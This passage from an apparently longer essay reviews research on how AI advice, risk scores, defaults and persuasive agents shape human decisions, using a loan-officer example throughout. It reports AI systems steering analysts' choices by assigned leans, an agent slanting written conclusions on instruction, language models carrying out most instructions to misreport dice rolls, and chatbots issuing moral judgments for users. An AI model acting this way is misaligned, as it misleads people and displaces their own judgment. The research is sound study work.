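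The risk of losing money helped a little. People who faced it asked for advice less often (4.93 times out of six instead of 5.44, in the second experiment) and gave more correct answers when they had the AI, but they still declined to answer far less often than people without it. Under that experiment's payment rule, the average person would have lost about 8 cents over the six questions without AI and about 38 cents with it.

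Still, answering was reasonable given how confident people were. When a right answer gains as much as a wrong one loses, answering is worthwhile if the chance of being right is above 50%, and people with the AI put theirs at 73.5% when money was at stake. Their mistake was believing the AI, and nothing on the screen indicated that it was bad at this kind of question.

Whether people decline to answer depends on their stopping rule, the threshold at which they decide they know enough. Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that a fluent answer lowers this threshold. If they are right, a chatbot can change the stopping rule without notice to the user. An officer who would have asked the baker for another six months of accounts might decide the file is complete once it contains a confidently worded paragraph about cash flow.

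The experiments don't show whether "I don't know" answers would drop as much if the AI were usually right, or whether that drop would be a problem, since replacing a blank with a correct answer is normally an improvement. The experiments also used only one kind of trivia, and it is easier to be casual about a question on a cartoon turtle than about a decision on somebody's loan.

### Whether people learn to distrust a bad adviser

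Marcoccia and colleagues tested payment without feedback, while Jones and colleagues tested feedback in four experiments. These were close to a conceptual replication of Shaw and Nave's work, but with a different task. People answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, and then discussed five of them with an adviser. In the first four discussions, the adviser argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the person. The instructions warned that the adviser might be wrong.

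In the first experiment, people learned the correct answer after each discussion. In the final discussion, an adviser with a perfect record persuaded them 95% of the time, and one that had been wrong all four times persuaded them 61% of the time. In the second experiment, people never learned the correct answers, and the figures were 90% and 89%. There, an adviser's four wrong answers made almost no difference to whether it persuaded people, even though they later rated it as having been wrong more often than the accurate one.

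People had felt unsure about those final questions, which made persuasion easy. The third experiment used the question each person had answered correctly with the most confidence, and assigned feedback at random. With feedback, people abandoned their correct answer 67% of the time when the adviser had a good record and 21% when it had a bad one. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Some people saw a one-line hint from the AI instead of a discussion, and the hint was less persuasive in every condition. The 6% at the low end of the range comes from people who knew that four earlier hints had been wrong.

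Trust mostly began high and fell when people saw errors. In the fourth experiment, GPT-5 persuaded people 83% of the time across all discussions, and human advisers 65%. Nearly everyone who talked to GPT-5 realised it was an AI.

These rates are probably higher than an ordinary chatbot would produce, because Jones and colleagues told the models to be as persuasive as possible and allowed them to say false things. The models had the same instructions with and without feedback, so the instructions don't explain the difference between those two conditions. That difference suggests that feedback accounted for much of the effect in Shaw and Nave's third study.

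Lenders rarely get feedback this good. A bank hears little about the applicants it refused, and it cannot tell from a single default that an estimated 18% chance of default was wrong.

### People who ignore or correct the machine

People can also react too strongly to a machine's mistakes. In *Algorithm aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) showed participants forecasts by a statistical model, a person, both or neither. Participants then chose whether the model's or the person's future forecasts would determine their pay. Those who had seen the model forecast, and so had seen it err, were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it outperform the person.

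People trust a machine less after seeing it make mistakes, which may explain both this result and the apparently opposite one in the chatbot experiments. That reaction helped people when Jones and colleagues' adviser was always wrong, but it costs them money when the alternative is a human forecaster who is less accurate than the machine.

The kind of task matters too. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) points out that research on automation bias has mostly used diagnostic tasks, such as judging whether an engine has failed, where the truth can in principle be known. Research on aversion has mostly used prediction tasks, where even the best forecaster will often be wrong. Lending involves both, because the lender has to establish the bakery's takings and predict its chance of default.

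De-Arteaga and colleagues also studied a faulty system in real use, which laboratories rarely provide. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania runs a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect, and call workers decide which reports to investigate. From August 2016, they had a risk score from 1 to 20, calculated from hundreds of pieces of administrative data. If the score for a child's risk of being placed outside the home reached 18, a worker needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate. The county later discovered that a glitch had fed the model some wrong inputs, often zeros, so some of the scores workers saw were too high or too low.

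The workers followed the score less often when it was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They had more information than the people in the puzzle experiments, because they had heard the call and could look up the family's history themselves. The summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* attributes their better decisions to their access to the correct records.

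This evidence is encouraging but limited. Most of the wrong scores were only slightly wrong, and the errors were not randomly assigned. A score counted as wrong if it differed from the one the model would have produced with correct inputs, whether or not it was accurate about the child. De-Arteaga and colleagues also warn against treating agreement with a score as a measure of trust. Risk was only one of the things the workers had to consider, so a worker could believe the score and still have good reason not to investigate.

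Teachers did worse on an easier task. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave 1,339 Greek teachers a piece of student work marked 5 out of 10 and asked what mark it deserved. A checklist showed which of the five answers were correct. Some teachers saw work with four correct answers, which deserved an 8, so the 5 was too harsh. Others saw work with one correct answer, which deserved a 2, so the 5 was too lenient. Each teacher was randomly assigned to be told either that a colleague had given the 5 or that an AI had.

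When the mark was too harsh, teachers who believed it came from an AI ended up 1.58 points away from the fair mark on average, compared with 1.38 points for teachers who believed it came from a colleague. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimated the gap between the two groups at 0.30 points, which makes the error 22% larger with the AI label. When the mark was too lenient, the label made no detectable difference. Teachers seem to have taken harshness as a sign of competence in a machine. The effect of the AI label was clearest among younger teachers and those confident with technology, although the comparisons between types of teacher are imprecise.

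The original mark influenced the teachers more than the label saying who had given it. The 5 was wrong by three points in every case, and although the teachers had a checklist, their own marks were still wrong by 1.4 to 1.9 points on average. They removed at most about half of the error, whoever had supposedly given the original mark. The experiment is therefore as much evidence of deference to any mark already on the page as it is of deference to AI.

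### What an answer key cannot settle

Goulas and colleagues treat 8 and 2 as the correct marks because the checklist implies them. Some teachers objected to that way of marking in comments at the end of the survey. They mentioned illness, learning difficulties and abuse at home, and one asked how to grade a girl who would be married off at 12 if she had to repeat a year. A mark of 4 for work that the checklist puts at 2 counts as a two-point error, whether the teacher was following the AI or a colleague, or had decided that a mark should reflect more than the number of correct answers.

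The puzzle and quiz experiments avoid this difficulty because the researchers had already decided what counted as correct. Besides the answer, participants could hand over at most the decision about when to stop, as Marcoccia's participants may have done. Only the call workers in Allegheny County had to weigh considerations against each other, and De-Arteaga and colleagues judged the score by whether its inputs were correct.

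For this reason, none of the percentages can be applied to a bank's choice between a 15% and a 20% cut-off. People might defer more on a question like that, because no one can tell a loan officer afterwards that 15% was the wrong answer, and Jones and colleagues' participants became careful through that kind of feedback. People might also defer less. Jones and colleagues found that people were harder to move when they were sure of their position, and an officer who has lent to shops for twenty years may have firmer views about what a default does to a family than about the price of a ball.

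## When people adopt the machine's criteria

A bank could test how much its software influences loan officers by randomly assigning them different cut-offs. In Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin ran a similar test on professional analysts working with an AI agent. When two options were defensible, the analysts usually chose the one the agent favoured.

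### Fifty analysts and a coin

The 50 analysts all had experience in causal inference, the branch of statistics for working out what caused a result. Each used Claude Code, Anthropic's AI agent for writing and running code, to assess an advisory programme at a fictional farming cooperative. They had to judge whether the programme made farms more productive and recommend whether to extend or end it.

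Each analyst made four choices about method to reach that recommendation. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists the two options for each choice, and OBOZ.UA's *Чи може ШІ маніпулювати нашими рішеннями* gives the share of analysts who took the option their agent favoured. The last column converts that share into the effect of the agent's lean.

| Choice | One option | The other option | Chose the agent's option | Effect of the lean |
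|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost | 92% | 84 points |
| Weighting | Every farm counts equally | Farms count by how much they produce | 90% | 80 points |
| Method of comparison | Difference-in-differences | Levels, with adjustment | 82% | 64 points |
| Farms covered | Farms enrolled in the programme | The cooperative's full membership | 81% | 62 points |

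Difference-in-differences compares the change over time at farms in the programme with the change at other farms. The alternative compares how productive the two groups are, after adjusting for other differences between them.

A coin flip decided which option the agent would favour for each analyst and each choice, and nobody told the analysts. The researchers instructed the agent to argue for its option without misrepresenting the data, and to abandon it if the evidence went against it.

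A competent analyst could defend either option in each row, but choosing one also means taking a position on what the programme is for. Yield per hectare is a good measure if the cooperative wants to grow more food, while yield per unit of cost suits a cooperative that wants its members to spend their money better.

### From 86% agreement to a 72-point effect

On average, the analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time. Without the agent's influence, the figure would have been about 50%, however popular either option was. For example, if 90% of analysts always preferred yield per hectare, 90% of those whose agent favoured it would agree with their agent, as would 10% of those whose agent favoured yield per unit of cost. With half the analysts in each group, the average would be 50%.

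As with the bank's cut-offs, the effect of the lean is a difference, *a* − *b*. Here *a* is the share who choose yield per hectare when the agent favours it, and *b* the share who choose it when the agent favours the alternative. With the coin splitting analysts evenly, the rate of agreement is

[*a* + (1 − *b*)] / 2 = 0.86, so *a* − *b* = 2 × 0.86 − 1 = 0.72.

Out of 100 choices, if no analyst reacts against the agent, 72 go whichever way the agent leans and the other 28 come out the same regardless. The coin matches half of those 28 by chance, so it matches 86 choices in total (72 + 14).

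### Analysts who had already taken a view

Some analysts stated a preference before the agent had made its case. They changed their minds 60% of the time when the agent then argued for the other option, and 6% of the time when it agreed with them. The 6% serves as a baseline, because people sometimes reconsider without anyone arguing with them. Since the coin decided whether the agent agreed or disagreed, the agent caused the 54-point difference.

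Having a view seems to have made analysts slightly less likely to choose the agent's option. The agent was equally likely to disagree or agree with analysts who had stated a view, so they would have ended up with its option about 77% of the time, the average of 60% and 94%. The overall rate was 86%, which implies that analysts who hadn't stated a view followed the agent more than 86% of the time. But those who spoke up first may have cared most about that particular choice, so the comparison can't establish that asking for a view first would make people harder to sway, although the researchers propose it as a remedy.

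### Who the analysts thought had decided

After the task, 77% of the analysts used their agent's arguments in at least one explanation of their choices, sometimes almost word for word. Only 15% mentioned that an argument had come from the AI. Of all the analysts, 52% rated the final recommendation as more their own judgment than the agent's, but according to OBOZ.UA, the agent had swayed them about as much as those who gave it more of the credit. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* adds that analysts who followed the agent closely were about as confident in their conclusions as everyone else.

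Repeating an argument without naming its source isn't necessarily dishonest. Analysts who have to justify a method normally give the reason for it, and where they got that reason may seem irrelevant. Some may already have had the same argument in mind. Still, Turner seems right to conclude that asking people how much they relied on an AI gives an incomplete picture of how much it influenced them. A bank would learn little by asking its loan officers whether they reached their own decisions.

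Experienced people were poor at noticing this kind of influence before chatbots existed. Requarth (2026), in *Why expertise won’t protect you from AI’s influence*, describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents and undergraduates property listings with altered asking prices. The asking price influenced the agents' valuations as much as the students', although the agents had seven to nine years of experience on average. The students admitted that the price had influenced them, while the agents largely denied it and pointed to the property's features, the neighbourhood and their professional judgment.

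Requarth also explains why experts who catch a wrong suggestion may miss a change of framework. A neuroscientist reading an AI's comments on a grant proposal can tell when the science is wrong. But if the AI points to a problem in the draft, that problem becomes prominent whether or not she accepts the fix. She can reject every suggestion and still end up thinking about different questions. By the same reasoning, a loan officer who deletes a chatbot's paragraph on seasonal trade has still spent ten minutes on seasonal trade that might have gone to the lease.

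Knowing more about AI may not help. Requarth cites a study in which people used ChatGPT on questions from the American law-school admission test. Participants with higher AI literacy were more confident but less accurate in judging how they had done.

### The effect on the final recommendation

The agent was also randomly assigned to favour or oppose extending the programme, but this influenced the analysts' recommendations much less. When it favoured an extension, 54% of the analysts recommended one, compared with 36% when it opposed one. This 18-point difference is a quarter of the average effect on the choices of method.

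Even those 18 points are uncertain. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* reports two tests on a fuller measure, which also counted the option of prolonging the programme. The effect was statistically significant at the usual 5% level without adjustment (p = 0.037), but not in the researchers' main model, which adjusted for some of the analysts' characteristics (p = 0.069). Both were one-sided tests, which test only for an effect in the expected direction and so make significance easier to reach.

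The researchers attribute this to the analysts having results by this stage and a threshold to compare them with: a productivity gain of 3–4%. Someone had already set the standard for a good programme, so the agent had less room to supply one. This fits the rest of the results, since nobody had given the analysts a rule for choosing between hectares and costs.

However, the results the analysts were comparing with the threshold depended partly on their own earlier choices. Suppose the programme raises yield per hectare by 6%, but farms following the advice spend 4% more. Yield per unit of cost then rises by only 1.9% (1.06 / 1.04 ≈ 1.019), so the programme clears the threshold on the first measure but not the second. Weighting can also change the result. If one large farm grows 90% of the cooperative's crop and gains 1%, while nine small farms share the rest and gain 6% each, the average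 gain is 5.5% per farm but only 1.5% when weighted by production.

An agent that had persuaded an analyst to use one measure could therefore have largely settled the recommendation before it was discussed. The 18 points measure only the effect of the last coin flip. They exclude any influence through the choice of measure, so they probably understate the agent's total influence on the recommendation.

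Real data can be just as sensitive to such choices. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) had AI agents repeat the economists Card and Krueger's analysis of a minimum-wage rise in American fast-food restaurants. Two choices drove most of the statistical significance of the results: how to measure employment, and whether to allow for fixed differences between restaurant chains. Two AI reviewers judged up to 99.5% of the agents' analyses methodologically sound. Reviewers who look for mistakes will pass sound analyses even when they measure employment differently.

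### Leans that nobody assigned

The main limitation of the Anthropic trial is that the researchers strengthened the agents' leans to measure the effect. The 72 points show how far an agent with a strengthened lean can move experienced analysts, and an ordinary agent would probably move them less. The trial also involved only one task, one profession and one model, Claude Opus 4.8. The farms were fictional, so the analysts had no first-hand knowledge of them and no stake in what happened to them.

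There was also no comparable group without AI. Another 11 analysts chose to work without an agent and took a median of 90 minutes, compared with 65 for those who had one. Six of the 11 made serious methodological errors, compared with three of the 50 with an agent. The agent seems to have helped, perhaps a lot, but the 11 had less experience on average and had chosen their own group. Measuring the effect of the lean doesn't require a comparable group without AI, because the coin provides the comparison, but such a group would be needed to find out whether analysts weigh their options less carefully when they have an agent.

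AI agents can favour certain conclusions even when no one has set them up to do so. The British innovation charity Nesta had agents redo a difference-in-differences analysis by its own staff, who had concluded that the data violated core assumptions of the model. No agent run reached that conclusion, even when its model and estimates were nearly identical to the staff's. Some runs raised concerns, but most described the results as reassuring and inconclusive, even when the evidence pointed towards a violation. The choice of model could also change the main estimate by up to 100%.

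Tendencies towards particular methods differ between products. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026), OpenAI's agent Codex varied its methods about as much as teams of human analysts did, and Claude Code varied them considerably more. This is evidence against the idea that every agent pushes its users towards the same method. When the researchers told Claude Code to select findings that supported a hypothesis, its estimates hardly changed, but it followed the instruction almost completely in its written conclusions. Someone who read only the summary, as busy people do, would have come away with a different impression from someone who read the estimates.

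These leanings are often accidents of how a company trained its model. In The Insider's *Аналитики в 86% случаев принимали решение, к которому их подталкивал ИИ-агент*, the Anthropic researchers warn that AI preferences may be arbitrary or conflict with people's interests, and may influence important policy and research even though nobody chose them.

### A score can change how much risk counts

Unlike the agents in the trial, a risk score offers no arguments, but it can still change how much weight people give to risk. Green and Chen (2021) tested this in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, with 2,140 members of the public. Some played officials deciding whether to release defendants before trial, and others decided on applications for government loans.

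A score can change how risky an applicant seems, which is its purpose, or how much risk the decision-maker will accept. In the earlier example of the baker, an officer without a score guesses that the chance of default is about 18%, considers what a second shop would do for the street, and lends. An officer who sees "18%" on the screen refuses. Both officers estimate the same risk, but the second acts as though the cut-off were 15%, even though nobody mentioned one.

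Green and Chen separated the two and found that the score changed how people weighed risk. In the loan setting, it made them more cautious at a given level of risk, and this shift alone reduced government aid by 8.3%. In the pretrial setting, it made them more sensitive to increases in risk, which widened the racial disparity in detention by 1.9%. Both shifts counteracted the potential benefits of more accurate predictions.

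A likely reason is that the score puts a precise figure on one consideration, the risk of default, and none on the others, such as the value of a second bakery. Green and Chen's participants were members of the public in a simulation, and an experienced lender might have steadier priorities. Even so, the result undermines a common defence of risk scores, that they only inform a decision and leave the priorities to people.

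### The first plan on the screen

Software can also influence which options people consider. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) studied this in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, with 30 airline pilots who had to reroute a flight already in the air. The pilots used different versions of a planning tool. In the simplest, the pilot sketched possible routes and the computer worked out their consequences. In another, the pilot could set limits, for example on turbulence, and the computer looked for a route within them. In the most automated version, the computer proposed a route without being asked.

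Which version of the tool the pilots used strongly affected how they explored the problem and what they chose. The automated version's weakness appeared when the computer produced a poor plan because its model of the situation left out something important. *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems* (1997), a later paper by the same three researchers, concluded that an early recommendation can affect how people assess the situation as well as how they compare the alternatives.

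The usual safeguard against a bad recommendation is a competent person who checks it. A pilot who has already sketched three routes can compare the computer's plan with them, but one who sees the plan first tends to ask whether it is acceptable, and a mediocre plan can be acceptable. A loan officer given a finished memo about the full £40,000 similarly tends to ask whether the memo is acceptable.

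The flight studies involved small groups of pilots and software that is now more than thirty years old, so they can't indicate how often people accept a poor plan from a modern agent. But they show that the order of events matters even among highly trained people with good reason to be careful.

### Opinions that shift while people write

People turn to writing assistants for help with wording and may come away with different opinions. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat, Buschek and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while others used an assistant that the researchers had set up to suggest text favouring one side of the question as they typed.

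The assistant affected both what people wrote and the opinions they reported in a survey afterwards. The posts alone would have been weak evidence that anyone's opinion had changed, since a writer in a hurry may accept a sentence without believing it. The survey suggests that some people had moved towards the opinions in the text they had accepted.

Requarth describes a similar experiment, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026, on topics such as genetically modified organisms and the death penalty. Again, people's attitudes moved towards the slant of the suggestions, and most didn't notice. They tended to call the suggestions reasonable and balanced. Neither warning people in advance nor telling them about the slant afterwards made a difference.

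A change of opinion doesn't show that someone has adopted the machine's criteria, since they may have changed their mind about the death penalty for reasons they thought through. But a suggestion that begins "The main question is whether it deters crime" does supply a criterion. A writer who accepts it and carries on will write about deterrence, perhaps without having decided that deterrence matters more than the risk of executing an innocent person. The failure of the warnings is the more worrying result, because a warning is easy to add and is probably the first thing a software company will try.

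### How often people hand over value judgments in ordinary use

All of these experiments put people in situations built by researchers. Sharma, McCain, Douglas and colleagues (2026) studied ordinary use instead. For *Who's in Charge?*, they used an automated, privacy-preserving method to analyse about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. They looked for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation would leave the user with a distorted picture of reality, with value judgments that were not authentically their own, or acting against their own values.

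Severe cases were rare, at roughly one conversation in 2,100 for value judgments. Mild cases were much more common, and rates were higher in conversations about relationships and lifestyle. In some conversations, the chatbot made definite moral judgments about people based only on the user's description. In others, it wrote complete messages on delicate personal matters, which users seemed to send unchanged. Users tended to give higher ratings to conversations with more disempowerment potential, so a company that trains its model on user approval could make the problem worse.

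The rates of one in 2,100 and 86% measure different things. The Anthropic trial counted only moments when an analyst faced a judgment call and an agent pushed one way. Most chatbot conversations contain no such moment, because the user wants something like a recipe or a corrected formula. Even at one in 2,100, a service that handled 100 million conversations a day would produce nearly 48,000 severe cases in that time.

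The method would also miss much of what the trial found. An analyst who lets an agent choose yield per hectare as the criterion would be unlikely to register as severely disempowered, and the transcript would read as a polite, competent discussion of farm data. The method could also overcount harm, because Sharma and colleagues measured only the potential for it. They could see what the chatbot wrote, but not whether the user later reconsidered and decided otherwise.

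### Persuasion and displacement

An obvious objection is that none of this counts as displacement. Both options in the Anthropic trial were defensible and, as TecnoAndroid points out, following a convincing and methodologically sensible argument does not mean giving up one's intellectual independence. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which bypasses that scrutiny by deceiving them. The agents in the trial gave reasons and had orders not to misrepresent the data, so by this standard they were persuading.

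The objection is correct about some of the analysts. An analyst who compares yield per hectare with yield per unit of cost, and finds the agent's case for hectares stronger, has examined the criterion and made their own choice. People change their minds this way whenever a colleague makes a good point, and it would be perverse to count that as a loss.

But the coin flip makes it hard to believe that this describes most of them. The data, the task and the strength of the case for each option were the same whichever way the coin fell. If the analysts had generally weighed the best case for both options, their agent's preference would have mattered little, but it made a difference of 72 points. More likely, many of them weighed the case they heard, perhaps carefully, but never put together the case for the other option. OBOZ.UA reports a similar explanation from the researchers: experts often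 form a view only as they work, so an agent that argues well for one option can pass on its assumptions before the person has given the other enough attention.

A second defence is that the analysts had no preference. If two methods are equally good, an analyst loses nothing by accepting the suggestion and avoids an argument. This may well account for some of the 72 points. It is a weaker explanation for the 60% who abandoned a view they had already stated, though they may have held that view only mildly. Analysts who don't mind which method they use may also still care about the results. If an analyst would recommend extending the programme on one measure and ending it on the other, there is good reason to run both.

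Neither defence applies to Green and Chen's results. A score of 18% contains no argument for caring more about default, so nobody can have been persuaded by it. Requarth gives a starker example, in which German legal professionals rolled loaded dice before deciding on a sentence, and higher rolls led to longer sentences. Writing assistants fall somewhere in between, because their suggestions may contain real arguments but reach people who are busy writing.

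The trial did not measure directly whether the analysts had considered the alternative. A future trial could ask each analyst, before revealing the coin flip, for the best argument for the option they had turned down. It could also have a second agent argue for that option once the analyst had chosen. Analysts whom the first agent had convinced on the merits should mostly keep their choice. If most analysts switched again, the first agent had probably persuaded them because they had heard only its side.

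## How software and workload move the thinking away from the person

A loan officer may have firm views about what defaulting on a loan does to a family, but those views affect a decision only if the software allows for them and the officer has time to apply them. In his article for the World Economic Forum, Bader uses the term "autonomy paradox" for this situation, in which people still visibly make the choice but technology arranges the conditions in which they make it. By the time the officer clicks "approve", the software may have ranked the applicants, summarised their files and preselected one answer.

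*Behind the Paper*, an essay on a Springer Nature community site, uses the same phrase for the gap between feeling free and controlling how one's preferences form. Bader's use is closer to deliberative displacement, because an officer can lose control of the options and criteria whether or not the choice feels free. Both pieces make arguments without presenting data. The evidence comes from studies of the separate mechanisms, and it is much stronger for some than for others.

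### Filters and ranked lists

A filter removes options before anyone compares them. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment systems, lists location, salary band and minimum credentials as typical filters. A recruiter looking at the resulting ranked list can't tell who is missing. The review argues that developers should show what each rule is, where it came from and when someone may override it, rather than hide the rules in an opaque score. If a bank's software required three years of accounts, the loan officer would never see an application from a baker with two excellent years.

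A filter does less damage when people have another way to find what it removed. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) reports that recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, can ignore the candidates the system recommends, or look at them and then search the database for more. An officer who sees only the filtered list of applications cannot search for the ones it leaves out.

Ranking affects which options people notice, and the order can depend on technical choices that few users would think to ask about. *Humble AI in the real-world* (2025) describes a prototype hiring tool that lets users switch between two ways of ranking the same people. One treats each candidate's score as exact, while the other allows for uncertainty in the scores and sorts people by their expected rank. Switching methods brings up a different set of candidates.

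The order in which people see options can change how they judge them. *Anchor-proofness in Voting* (2026) gives a formal example in which voters' opinions of earlier projects affect their opinions of later ones. Presenting the projects in a different order changes which one wins, even though every voter's underlying preferences stay the same. The example proves that this can happen but doesn't show how often it does.

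### Defaults

A default determines what happens if the person does nothing. It can affect any part of a decision, from the weights in a risk score to the verdict.

In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) studied 19 veterinary radiologists who looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. The on-screen form started every finding at "no" and a likelihood of 0%. This was sensible, because only about 7% of the findings were present, and clicking "no" more than a thousand times would have been tedious. But the form would record the same answer whether a radiologist had carefully ruled out a finding or forgotten to look for it.

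Fogliato and colleagues did not compare different starting values, so their form illustrates how a default works but does not measure its effect. There is little evidence on defaults in AI decision tools compared with, for example, the evidence on showing a recommendation early.

### One number for several concerns

A single score takes the choice of criteria and their weights away from the person using it. Suppose a bank's software rates applicants from 0 to 100 on cash flow and on security, then averages the two. A baker with 90 for cash flow and 50 for security gets 70, and so does a florist with 70 for each. A loan officer who worries mainly about security would treat them differently, but can't tell them apart from the average. If the developer had given cash flow 70% of the weight, the baker would have scored 78 and ranked above the florist.

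The veterinary software reduced its output further by marking a finding with a red triangle when its confidence reached 60%. It used the same threshold for every finding, although a vet might want a warning about a life-threatening condition at 20%. The radiologists could also see the percentages and apply their own thresholds, but the triangle was easier to notice.

Combining ratings can also hide important disagreements. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* cites a study that compared GPT-4's ratings of real résumés with recruiters' and found limited agreement, with differences that varied from one quality to another. A recruiter who saw only a total would not know which quality to question. Putting a precise figure on risk can also make people give it more weight, as Green and Chen found with loan decisions.

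### A recommendation before the person has a view

A recommendation that comes first can affect how people interpret the evidence, as it did with the airline pilots' planning tool.

Fogliato and colleagues tested this order. Some radiologists saw the AI's findings alongside the X-ray, while others recorded a provisional diagnosis first and could change it after seeing the findings. Those who recorded a diagnosis first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and spent about as long on the task as the others.

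Agreeing with the AI more improved the radiologists' diagnoses only slightly, even though it was more accurate than they were, because they also accepted some of its mistakes. The order made very little difference for critical or life-threatening findings, perhaps because people look harder when an animal might die.

The radiologists who made a diagnosis before seeing the AI's rarely revised it afterwards, so they may have become attached to their own first answers instead. The study had only 19 participants and used X-rays chosen because experts had disagreed about them, so it is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size in a normal clinic.

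*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) gives a rough measure of how much an AI's estimate influences experts in pathology. The experts estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue samples, and in their final estimates they gave the AI's figure nearly as much weight as their own first one. If an expert first estimated 40% and the AI estimated 60%, the final estimate tended to be close to 50%. This happened whether the AI's figure would make the estimate better or worse.

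Time pressure strengthened the effect, although Shaw and Nave's countdown did not make people follow faulty advice more often. The results may differ because a pathologist in a hurry can move part of the way towards the AI's figure, whereas someone solving a puzzle has to accept or reject the chatbot's answer.

### Fluent, one-sided explanations

An explanation affects how people weigh evidence. If it gives good reasons for one answer and none for the others, the reader has to think of the missing reasons.

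In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested this with the AI-written summaries that Amazon puts above customer reviews. They made positive and negative versions of the real summary for each of four products, including a camera and a dog leash. The camera's positive summary praised its battery life and menus, and the negative one criticized them. The 278 participants saw the product description, then the summary and four customer reviews, one after the other in either order. They rated the product on a five-point scale after each step.

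On average, a summary moved ratings by 0.64 points in its own direction. Using a statistical model, Wang and colleagues estimated the shift at about 0.9 points when people read the summary before the reviews, and about 0.4 when they read it afterwards. The reviews had a similar influence whether people read them first or second. When the summary and the reviews conflicted, people sided more with the reviews.

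A negative summary seen first lowered ratings by about 1.5 points, while a positive one raised them by only about 0.3. Part of the difference may be because the product description had already given people a good opinion, leaving their ratings more room to fall than to rise.

Participants consistently called the reviews more helpful than the summaries, even in conditions where the summaries had influenced them more. The stakes were low because participants only imagined buying something for a friend. The experiment also probably misses part of a summary's effect, because both versions of each summary covered the same features. The results show the effect of slanting a judgment about a feature such as battery life, but not the effect of mentioning that feature at all.

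### The cost of disagreeing

Software can also make it harder to override a recommendation than to accept it. Accepting a recommendation on a loan may take one click, while rejecting it requires a written reason, a supervisor's signature and an awkward conversation if the loan goes bad. Bader argues that if managers must defend every departure from the software, their oversight becomes a formality.

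A small calculation shows how far blame alone could push someone. Let *r* be the officer's own estimate of the chance that the software is wrong. Suppose wrongly following it brings the officer one unit of blame, and wrongly overriding it brings *k* units. Overriding then carries less expected blame when

*r* > *k* × (1 − *r*), or equivalently *r* > *k* / (1 + *k*).

If a wrong override and a wrong agreement bring equal blame, the officer should override whenever the software is more likely wrong than right. If a wrong override brings three times as much blame, the officer needs to be more than 75% sure that the software is wrong. An officer who is 70% sure that it has misjudged the baker will therefore agree with it to protect themselves. The paperwork for an override raises the threshold further.

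This mechanism affects the verdict and can leave the officer's reasoning intact. Over time, though, an officer who can't act on an objection has little reason to look for one, and may stop examining the criteria too.

The experimental evidence is indirect. In the X-ray study, radiologists who saw the AI's findings first and disagreed with them were more likely to want a colleague's second opinion than those who had made their own diagnosis first. They may have felt that contradicting the AI needed support, or they may have been less certain. Extra effort does not always deter people from overriding a system. The child-welfare workers studied by De-Arteaga and colleagues overrode faulty risk scores more often than correct ones, even when an override required a supervisor's approval.

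### A vague goal instead of a rule

How people give instructions can also determine how much of the framework they have to think through. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, studied this with a game in which people saw ten rolls of a die and earned one cent for each point they reported. Honest reports were worth 35 cents, and reporting a six every time was worth 60. Some people reported the rolls themselves, while others instructed a simple program to report them, in one of three ways.

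| Who reported the rolls | What the person had to specify | Honest |
|---|---|---|
| The person | Each result | 95% |
| A program following rules | Which number to report for each possible roll | about 75% |
| A program trained on examples | Which of three sets of example reports to use | about 50% |
| A program with a goal | A point on a dial from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | about 15% |

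The first experiment had 597 participants. A second, with 801, let people choose whether to delegate. About half did, and the pattern among them was almost the same.

To cheat with rules, a person has to write an instruction such as "when the roll is a two, report a six". With the dial, they can ask for more profit and leave the program to misreport the roll. Köbis and colleagues argue that this makes cheating morally easier, because people never have to tell the machine explicitly what to do.

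The experiment can't separate two kinds of people who turned the dial. Some probably knew what would happen and preferred not to spell it out. Others may have picked a middle setting without working out that it would produce false reports. This second group fits the definition of displacement better, because the program settled a rule they had not examined. Köbis and colleagues counted any setting except full accuracy as dishonest.

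Banks could create the same difference in how managers set lending rules. A manager who writes "refuse anyone with more than a 15% chance of default" has to look at the number. A slider from "cautious" to "growth" also sets a number, but the manager may never see it or think about the applicants on either side of it.

Chat can be less vague than the dial. When 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language, only about 25% described their own instructions as asking for dishonest reports, roughly the same share as with rules. In that task, they were also no more likely to ask a machine to cheat than to ask a person.

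The bigger difference was between human assistants, who carried out roughly 25% to 40% of instructions to cheat fully even though refusing cost them money, and language models, which carried out roughly 60% to 95%, depending on the task. The models tested, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are old, so those rates may not apply to current ones. Still, the result suggests that delegating to a machine can remove someone who might question an instruction. A junior colleague might ask whether the manager really means to refuse every seasonal business, which would make the manager examine the rule.

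Köbis and colleagues suggest letting people choose not to delegate, or making that the default. After both delegating the task and doing it themselves, 74% of participants said they would rather do it themselves in future.

### More output than anyone can read

All of these mechanisms can affect someone who has only one file to review and plenty of time. A heavy workload also affects what people choose to examine at all, and it makes every other mechanism harder to resist.

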